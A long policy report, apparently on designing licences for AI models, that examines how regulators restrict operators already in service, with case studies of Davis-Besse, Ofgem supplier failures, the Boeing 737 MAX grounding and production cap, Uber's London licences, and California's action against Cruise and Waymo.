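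Warning signs appeared for years. Rust-coloured deposits repeatedly clogged air filters inside the building, and a crust of boric acid covered part of the lid. During a shutdown in 2000, workers did not clean all of it off, so nobody could inspect the metal underneath. Engineers blamed the deposits on leaking joints higher up. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the problem but that its inspections had given it an incomplete picture of the plant. The resident inspectors had access to the evidence, but nobody recognised what it meant.

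In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect similar nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency instead accepted a compromise date of 16 February. In March workers discovered a hole through about six inches of steel, which had left only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

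The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. The inspector general also criticised the agency for in effect demanding proof that the plant was unsafe before ordering a shutdown, when the proper test was whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The difference was decisive because getting that proof required shutting the reactor down to inspect it.

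Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then, and FirstEnergy paid it. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections. The closure cost the company roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, far more than either penalty. The prospect of such a loss gives operators a strong reason to prevent serious damage, but also a reason to postpone any inspection that might reveal it.

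### Britain's 36 conditions

A nuclear site licence in Britain comes with 36 standard conditions, which are much the same at every site. They are short, and most require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for purposes such as training staff or managing radioactive waste. The operator writes the detailed arrangements, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether they are adequate. ONR can also approve particular arrangements, and the operator then can't change them without ONR's agreement.

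Several conditions closely match the American rules. Condition 7 requires arrangements for reporting and investigating incidents. Condition 22 requires the operator to classify modifications by their importance for safety. ONR can require the operator to carry out a major modification in stages and to obtain its consent before each one. Under condition 23, the operator must produce a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that an operation is safe, and derive operating limits from it. These limits serve much the same purpose as American technical specifications.

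Two further conditions concern shutdown. Condition 31 requires the operator to shut down any plant or process if ONR tells it to, within whatever time ONR sets. Condition 30 requires periodic shutdowns for inspection and maintenance, and ONR can specify that the plant may not restart without its consent. This power over restarts avoids some of the difficulty the NRC faced in 2001, because the operator has to justify restarting the reactor, instead of the regulator having to justify interrupting its operation.

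The British approach adapts easily to new technology because its conditions contain few technical figures that can go out of date. It also depends heavily on the regulator's expertise, because an inspector has to understand the plant to decide whether an arrangement is "adequate", but not to check whether a 72-hour deadline was met.

A nuclear site can still be dangerous after its licence is revoked, so British law keeps the former holder responsible for the site until either ONR is satisfied that no danger from radiation remains or someone else takes over the licence.

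### Moving customers when a supplier fails

Ofgem's standard conditions for British energy suppliers cover matters such as billing, complaints, the treatment of vulnerable customers and, increasingly, the supplier's finances. If a supplier breaks them, Ofgem can order it to comply, make it compensate customers, or fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover. Large fines can deter a profitable company but do little to deter one that is running out of money.

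Ofgem can remove a failing supplier without cutting off its customers because other companies run the power stations, wires and pipes. Someone still has to buy the customers' energy and bill them, so when Ofgem revokes the licence, on as little as 24 hours' notice if the supplier is insolvent, it appoints another company as the supplier of last resort. It usually invites companies to compete for the role, but if necessary it can direct one to accept, as long as the extra customers would not seriously harm that company's ability to supply its existing ones. Households move automatically, normally keep any credit in their accounts, and can later switch to another supplier.

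This system faced its hardest test in 2021 and 2022, when wholesale gas prices rose steeply while Ofgem's price cap limited what suppliers could charge most households. Many small suppliers had not bought enough energy in advance. Nearly 30 suppliers, serving about four million households, failed. Ofgem moved the customers of almost all these companies to other suppliers without interrupting their supply.

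The exception was Bulb, which had more than 1.5 million customers. A supplier taking them all on at once would have had to buy a huge amount of energy at prices above the cap. In November 2021 the government instead placed Bulb in special administration, a form of insolvency in which court-appointed managers keep an essential company running. Ministers initially made £1.7 billion available for this, and Octopus Energy took over Bulb's customers in December 2022. A continuity arrangement that relies on competitors may therefore fail when one of the largest companies collapses, or when the same shock weakens all the competitors. A regulator would need public money or some other reserve for those cases.

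The transfers were also expensive. Replacement suppliers had to buy energy for their new customers at crisis prices, and they recovered much of the extra cost through a levy that ended up on everyone's bills, including those of customers whose own suppliers had been run carefully. In June 2022 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, put the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household, excluding Bulb. It also criticised Ofgem for letting suppliers enter the market and grow with very little money of their own. Some had in effect financed themselves with customers' advance payments.

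Ofgem introduced stricter checks on new suppliers in 2019, before the crisis, and has since tightened the financial conditions. From 2025 it set a target for household suppliers to hold £115 of capital for each customer who buys both gas and electricity from them. Suppliers have to earn or borrow that money, so customers probably still pay for some of the protection, but they do so in advance, and more of the risk falls on the supplier's owners.

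These failures are strong evidence that a regulator can withdraw licences from companies that provide an essential service, but weaker evidence that it would do so as a punishment, because the suppliers Ofgem dealt with had already run out of money. Transferring customers was also unusually simple because all suppliers provide identical electricity, whereas competing AI models differ.

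## How do aviation and taxi licences let regulators restrict an operator already in service?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American aircraft makers and airlines, needs restrictions that leave a company in business. When a British energy supplier loses its licence, another company can take over its customers within days. Nobody could replace Boeing's output of passenger jets that quickly, because Airbus is its only large rival and has years of orders waiting. Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, had a similar difficulty with Uber and dealt with it mainly through short licences.

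### Permission for the design, the factory and the airline

Some proposals for an AI regulator use aviation as a model. Aviation regulators split permission into layers, and an airline can carry passengers on a new jet only if all four permissions below are in force.

| Permission | Who holds it | What it covers | A restriction short of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Manufacturer | The design | Require a design change |
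| Production certificate | Manufacturer | Building that design in approved factories | Refuse a new model or production line |
| Airworthiness certificate | Owner of the aircraft | One individual aircraft | Withhold it until an inspector has checked the aircraft |
| Operating certificate | Airline | Commercial flights | Remove an aircraft type, route or airport |

When the FAA approved the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, it issued an amended type certificate and updated the production limitation record, which lists the models Boeing may build (FAA, 2026).

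An airline's operating certificate lasts until the airline surrenders it or the FAA ends it, according to the eCFR's *Duration and surrender of certificate and operations specifications*. The detailed terms are in a separate document, the operations specifications, which the eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications* requires every scheduled airline to have. These terms include which aircraft the airline may use, where it may fly and how often it must overhaul its equipment.

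The FAA can amend these specifications without changing the airline's certificate. Under *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), an amendment normally takes effect at least 30 days after the airline receives notice of it. If the airline petitions for reconsideration within those 30 days, the amendment is suspended until the FAA responds, unless the FAA has found an emergency.

### Emergency orders

Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA amend, modify, suspend or revoke "any part of a certificate" if an investigation shows that safety and the public interest require it. The section covers type, production, airworthiness and operating certificates. The FAA must first give its reasons and, except in an emergency, let the holder answer them. The holder can then appeal to the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

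An appeal normally suspends the FAA's order, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review that declaration, and the NTSB has five days to decide. It must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of filing.

In the five-day review, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true and decide only whether a delay would then probably compromise safety, according to the procedural rules published by CustomsMobile. A company therefore cannot keep flying just by disputing the facts. It can dispute them in the main appeal, where the NTSB isn't bound by the FAA's findings and can replace a suspension or revocation with a fine.

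Section 46105 of the U.S. Code gives the FAA a broader power to issue immediate orders in a safety emergency, with or without notice, to anyone under its aviation authority. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency, but it does not have to show that a particular company did anything wrong. In November 2025, when a government shutdown had left air traffic control short-staffed, the FAA issued an emergency order cutting airline operations at 40 airports, according to AAAE's *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*.

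### New duties for aircraft already flying

Engineers often discover a fault years after the FAA has approved a design, when thousands of aircraft may share it. The FAA then issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule for every aircraft of that type. The eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* requires the FAA to find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how crews operate the aircraft.

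Whoever operates the aircraft must comply, even if the manufacturer caused the fault. Each flight that does not comply is a separate violation. Operators can fix the problem another way only if the FAA approves their proposal. They can usually get permission to fly the aircraft to a repair base.

An ordinary airworthiness directive takes months because the FAA first publishes a proposal and considers comments, but in an emergency the FAA can issue one within a day. It can reach every American operator because each aircraft is on a public register and has maintenance records. An AI regulator could use a similar rule to make every company serving a particular model fix a newly discovered flaw, but the rule would be harder to enforce on downloaded copies because nobody keeps a register of them.

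### What delegation missed in the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve some of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's employees therefore did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Flying magazine reported that it did so in both fatal MAX crashes because of faulty data from a single sensor. During development Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA staff assessing it did not fully understand those changes. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

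A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld an important test result from the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test. Delegation saves a regulator time, but it can leave the regulator unaware of what it needs to ask.

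### The grounding of 2019 to 2020

The first MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Within days, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted nose-down movement. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a proper fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

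A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that dozens of countries had already done so while the FAA was still defending the aircraft's safety. The FAA said it changed its mind because new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between the two flights.

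The FAA's order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) relied on the broad emergency power in section 46105. It banned US airlines from operating the aircraft anywhere and anyone else from operating it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for example to test a repair or reach a storage site. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate.

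The order had no end date, and it did not suspend the type certificate or Boeing's production certificate. Boeing kept building the MAX until January 2020 and parked hundreds of jets it could not deliver. The order let the FAA stop the dangerous activity, flying, without first proving that the design was defective.

In November 2020 the FAA replaced the ban with conditions. For American aircraft already built, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) relied on a new airworthiness directive that required corrective action before further flight. The FAA had proposed this directive in August (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2020). Airlines had to install new software, and their pilots needed new training. New aircraft had to include the changes before they could receive an airworthiness certificate.

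The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue those certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume on alternating weeks. This created a rough experiment, because FAA inspectors and Boeing's employees were checking aircraft from the same production lines. After eight months the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from both. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the agency would return full authority in July 2026. But Boeing's employees knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so the result is weaker evidence of how they will behave once the comparison ends.

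### The production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The plug was missing four bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). Factory workers had removed it for a repair and refitted it without the bolts. The approved design was safe, so this time the problem was in production.

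The next day the FAA used an emergency airworthiness directive to ground 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours. But the FAA sent Boeing's first inspection instructions back for revision and wanted data from 40 trial inspections, so it did not approve a final procedure until 24 January.

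That same day the FAA (2024) said it would not allow any increase in MAX production, or any new production line, until Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The announcement gave no monthly figure, but Air Freight News reported that the limit was 38 aircraft, the rate at which Boeing had been trying to stabilise production before the accident. Reuters called the cap unprecedented.

The FAA also audited the factory for six weeks and found breaches of its manufacturing rules. It gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing them, then held weekly meetings and monthly reviews on its progress.

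For most of 2024, Boeing built far fewer than the 38 aircraft a month that the cap allowed. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) attributed this to the investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks. The cap did not limit production in practice until Boeing reached it in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October, after inspecting the production lines, and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026.

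As of late October 2026, Boeing was still struggling to hold 737 MAX production steady at 47 a month. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that Boeing had postponed the next increase to the second half of 2027. In November the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's Everett factory, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the company could not deliver jets from the new line there until it passed an FAA audit.

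The cap was a suitable restriction because the FAA could not realistically close Boeing. Airlines kept receiving aircraft, and the FAA could relax the limit in steps as Boeing improved. Boeing wanted growth most, so the cap also gave it more reason to cooperate than the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA sought for alleged violations around the time of the accident. Those fines were a small fraction of the price of one jet.

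The cap also hurt other companies. Southwest Airlines, for instance, cut its expected deliveries for 2024 the day after the announcement, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. It is hard to tell how much the cap improved quality, because Boeing also had extra inspectors, a new chief executive and a strike in the same period.

### Uber's licences in London

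A minicab journey in London needs three licences, for the driver, the vehicle and the operator that takes the booking. A driverless taxi has no driver to license, so more depends on the operator's permit. Transport for London can license an operator for up to five years, but only if it considers the operator "fit and proper". Uber received a five-year licence in 2012 and had to reapply repeatedly after that.

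| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | TfL extends the licence while it considers renewal | 4 months |
| September 2017 | TfL refuses renewal | None; Uber operates during its appeal |
| June 2018 | A court grants a licence | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL grants a licence | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses renewal | None; Uber operates during its appeal |
| September 2020 | A court grants a licence | 18 months |
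| March 2022 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |

In 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's licence because of how the company reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates and arranged their criminal record checks. TfL was also dissatisfied with Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could hide the real app from officials. When its appeal reached court, Uber accepted that the refusal had been correct but argued that the company had since changed. It had appointed independent directors to its British board and begun reporting serious allegations directly to the police. The judge granted a 15-month licence on conditions that included an independent report to TfL every six months on whether Uber's systems were working.

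TfL then found that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised people upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts. A passenger who checked the driver's face against the app would see a match, although the person driving was not the driver Uber had approved. Unauthorised drivers made at least 14,000 trips this way, all uninsured. Some had no minicab licence, and TfL had revoked the licence of at least one. A separate fault let drivers whom Uber had suspended or dismissed open a new account and carry passengers again.

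In September 2019 TfL granted Uber a licence for only two months, with further conditions on insurance and checks of drivers' documents. In November it refused to renew the licence because it thought similar faults might recur. In September 2020 the court found that Uber was now fit and proper "despite their historical failings", and granted an 18-month licence with conditions that Uber and TfL had agreed.

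### What a short term adds, and what an appeal takes away

When a licence expires, the company has to justify continuing to operate, as a British nuclear operator may have to before restarting a reactor. The regulator can then ask for new evidence and rewrite the conditions without a separate variation procedure. If TfL had given Uber another five-year licence in 2017, the next renewal would have come in 2022, three years after the problem with drivers' accounts came to light. TfL could still have acted sooner, but it would have had to begin the process itself.

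Short licences need frequent renewal, which takes staff time on both sides, and a company may hesitate to invest if it could lose its permission within months. A regulator can reduce these problems by lengthening the term as the company's record improves, as TfL did in 2022. The FAA does something similar with delegated authority. In 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to act on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing's production certificate has no expiry date.

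London's appeal rules considerably weakened the threat of refusing to renew a licence. An operator that appeals against a refusal can keep trading until the court decides, so Uber operated without interruption, although it had no current licence for about nine months after the first refusal and ten after the second. In both cases the court considered whether Uber was fit at the time of the hearing, not whether TfL had been right when it refused, so Uber could use the delay to fix the faults and win on its improved record. That probably made passengers safer, but it also meant that Uber faced little more than legal fees and a shorter licence after a serious failure.

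TfL can suspend or revoke an operator's licence immediately if public safety requires it, but it cannot make a refusal to renew take effect immediately. The FAA's emergency orders take effect before any appeal is decided, and the appeal can last no more than 60 days.

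## What have permits for driverless cars shown?

Driverless taxis are AI systems that already serve the public under licences, so they provide more direct evidence about AI licensing than radio masts, reactors or aircraft do. California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014. It has restricted both companies that built large driverless taxi services there, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026.

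### Two agencies and several permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The CPUC's fare rules build on the DMV's permits, as the CPUC (2026) explains in a letter approving a request from Waymo. A paid service therefore needs permission from both agencies, and either can stop it. For example, CBS News reported that Waymo still needed CPUC approval to serve San Diego after the DMV had widened the area where the company could drive.

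The DMV grants permission in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits for the first stage, six have received permits for the second, and Waymo is the only driverless company with a deployment permit.

California's DMV proposed a major revision of its rules in April 2025 and adopted it a year later. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, like the ones British nuclear operators write. Completing the mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. Human drivers in one recent study had about four crashes per million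 miles, so a car no safer than they are would have about a four in five chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case and the conditions that apply after deployment.

Each permit covers a defined set of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. This domain can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which the cars may drive without a human. A company that wants to go beyond those limits has to ask the DMV first. Waymo's map of its Northern California territory, for instance, marks an extension that the DMV approved in November 2025.

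Under the older rules, companies had to report each crash within ten days. Once a year, those testing cars also had to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. These figures were a poor measure of safety, because a company could improve them by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less. The 2026 rules focus on system failures, stuck cars and hard braking, and require companies to report how far their cars have driven.

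The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In August 2023, after several crashes, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV can now impose such a limit. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies have two minutes from receiving the order to direct their cars to leave. This is far quicker than any licence variation, and it works because companies must build the channel for receiving orders in advance.

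### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

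A Cruise engineer described the dragging on the company's internal chat at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees had the information before Cruise met the DMV later that day.

The two sides disagree about what the DMV saw at the meeting. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise's employees said they had played the full 45-second video, or tried to. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown. But Cruise accepts that none of its staff pointed out the dragging. They had planned to let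 the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, but it did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions, although GM was also its client.

Cruise also left out the dragging when it telephoned the CPUC that day. The CPUC asked for written details on 5 October, and Cruise replied on 19 October, the last day allowed. Cruise enclosed the full video but wrote in its summary only that the car had tried to pull over.

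San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video over a working connection on the afternoon after the crash, and asked about the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement only from another agency, and received the full video on 13 October. Having several regulators helped here because one agency knew something another had missed, although it can be inefficient.

### Suspension, small fines and the end of Cruise

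The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

The suspension took effect at once. Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the request would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise kept running. Uber, by contrast, kept operating in London throughout its appeals. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain what had caused the accident, show that it had tested a fix, and say why it had not shared complete data at first.

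| Agency | Main action against Cruise | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended two permits | None |
| CPUC | Suspended permission to carry passengers | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Required extra reporting for at least two years | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | Agreed to defer prosecution after Cruise admitted filing a false report | $500,000 |

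Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum it could, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reported that the CPUC declined to investigate independently, as San Francisco's transport agency wanted, and relied on the report Cruise had paid for. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, several times what it paid all the agencies together.

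GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so it could easily have paid all of these fines. The suspension did much more damage. Within days Cruise paused its driverless service in every city, and it soon recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023. A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension took away Cruise's main market and much of its credibility, but it did not close the company by itself, since Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers in other states before GM stopped the funding.

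The case also shows that a company can answer a regulator while leaving out important facts. A condition that only requires a company to "report incidents" lets the company choose which facts to include. A better condition would list what the report must contain, such as the complete recording and an account of everything the car did until it came to rest. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the full log of an incident, including what the model did after the company first thought the incident was over.

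### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway service, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

The corrections did not fully work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on a different freeway, another Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

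Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. The DMV also barred driverless testing on freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

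The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Cruise had also paused nationwide after a Californian order. A company that runs similar software everywhere has good reason to do this, because a fault one regulator finds probably exists elsewhere, and another accident would be hard to defend. One state can therefore influence operations nationwide, but only if the company cooperates.

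Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). This narrow restriction was easier to impose than a full suspension would have been, and the DMV acted within six days of the first November incident. But the DMV had already let Waymo return to the freeways once after inadequate fixes. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, because a developer could show that it had fixed every known example of a fault, and the fault could then reappear in slightly different circumstances.

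### A good average can hide a specific fault

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Across more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company found 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo compares its own crash reports with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive and for minor injuries that are never reported to the police.

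Waymo chose this method and benefits from the result, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied widely by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

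Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of those 270 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. This caution applies even more to AI models, which developers replace every few months.

The DMV's restriction is consistent with these figures, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still drive towards road workers in a situation it misreads. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem in November, because nobody had been hit. Under a licence that depended only on average results, the cars would have stayed on the freeway until they injured someone.

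### Federal reports and Britain's new law

The United States has no federal licence for driverless taxis, but NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. At first they had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report them. They must also report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

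The order gives NHTSA national data, which it publishes, and a basis for penalties. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because the company's early reports under the order left out the dragging. But companies do not have to report how far they have driven, so the data alone cannot show whose cars crash more often per mile. They do not have to report near misses either. NHTSA can investigate and force a recall, but it has no operating permit to suspend, so California could take Cruise's cars off the road sooner.

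Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines permission, reporting and investigation in one national law. A vehicle must be authorised as self-driving, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how it drives. A service with no human in charge also needs a licensed operator. The government must set safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can fine a company, order it to fix a problem, or vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

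The Act deals with what went wrong at Cruise. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information that the regulator needs, and the individuals responsible can go to prison. Separate inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, so the regulator would not have to rely on a report from the company's own lawyers. None of these provisions has been seriously tested. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

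### What a general-purpose model lacks

Police officers and passers-by can see when a driverless car drives badly, and a video of the Waymo passing the Highway Patrol spread widely online. By contrast, misuse of a hosted AI model happens out of public view, and the harm may appear weeks later on another company's computers.

A permit can also limit where a car drives. The boundary between a freeway and a city street is clear, the car can detect which one it is on, and the DMV could bar it from one while allowing it on the other. The uses of a general-purpose model have no comparably clear boundaries. A regulator could forbid it to help with cyberattacks, but engineers need the same skills to find and repair flaws, and the model often cannot identify who is asking. Limits on which customers have access, which tools the model can use or how many copies run at once would be closer to the DMV's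 limits on place and fleet size.

Waymo develops the software, runs the fleet and holds the permit, so the DMV knows which company to order to stop. A developer that serves its own AI model is in a similar position. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model reaches users through several companies, or when people have downloaded its weights.

Driving also has a human benchmark. Police have recorded crashes for decades, so a regulator can ask whether driverless cars crash less often per mile than human drivers. Nobody has an equivalent benchmark for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and answers children's questions.

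## Do licence holders comply, and do regulators act when they do not?

Prominent cases such as Cruise's suspension show what a regulator can do, but not how licence holders usually behave. Compliance is hard to measure because most records of it come from the companies themselves. The best evidence is about pollution, since researchers can take their own measurements at a factory's outlet or from a satellite and compare them with the official readings.

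### When breaking a condition pays

A company that cares only about money will break a condition if it gains more from the breach than it expects to lose. The breach pays if

G > p × q × S

where G is the gain, p is the chance that the regulator discovers the breach, q is the chance that it then imposes a sanction, and S is what that sanction costs the company.

Suppose an AI developer could save £1.5 million a year by leaving out a safeguard that its licence requires, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. The table uses invented figures to compare three sanctions.

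| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Chance that the regulator uses it after finding the breach | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | £5 million | 100% | £0.5 million |
| Three-month suspension | £40 million | 50% | £2 million |
| Revocation | £500 million | 1% | £0.5 million |

Only the suspension makes the breach unprofitable. Revocation would cost the developer a hundred times as much as the fine but is no better a deterrent, because the regulator almost never revokes a licence. The fine alone would be enough if the regulator had more than a 30 per cent chance of finding the breach.

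Managers rarely do this calculation. They may comply because they agree with the rule or fear a scandal, and few know how likely the regulator is to catch them. The calculation is still a quick way to spot sanctions that are too small, such as the fines on Cruise.

### Sanctions that rise in steps

The best-known theory of graduated sanctions is in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws a regulator's options as a pyramid. Most of the regulator's work is at the base, where it tries to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator should be "provokable but forgiving", so it eases off when the company starts to comply.

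A regulator that can only revoke licences will struggle to punish most violations, because revocation is too severe. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. Juries similarly acquit some defendants because they think the mandatory sentence is too harsh.

Fines and inspections that increase until a company complies also discourage delay. If the regulator instead negotiates over every breach, the company can profit by holding out, since the worst likely result is that it has to comply later.

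Ayres and Braithwaite also noticed that people inside a company can disagree. Safety managers at coal mines would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors usually got a useful tip from the staff during a visit. People confided in friendly inspectors, but they also had more reason to cooperate with an agency that sometimes punished. An AI regulator would probably need such tips even more, because employees see internal tests and arguments that never reach the public.

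This theory rests mostly on observation and reasoning. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) quantifies it using the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant with serious violations a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. The data covered 107,705 plants, according to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* In the paper's model, each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing that its record will affect how the regulator treats it later.

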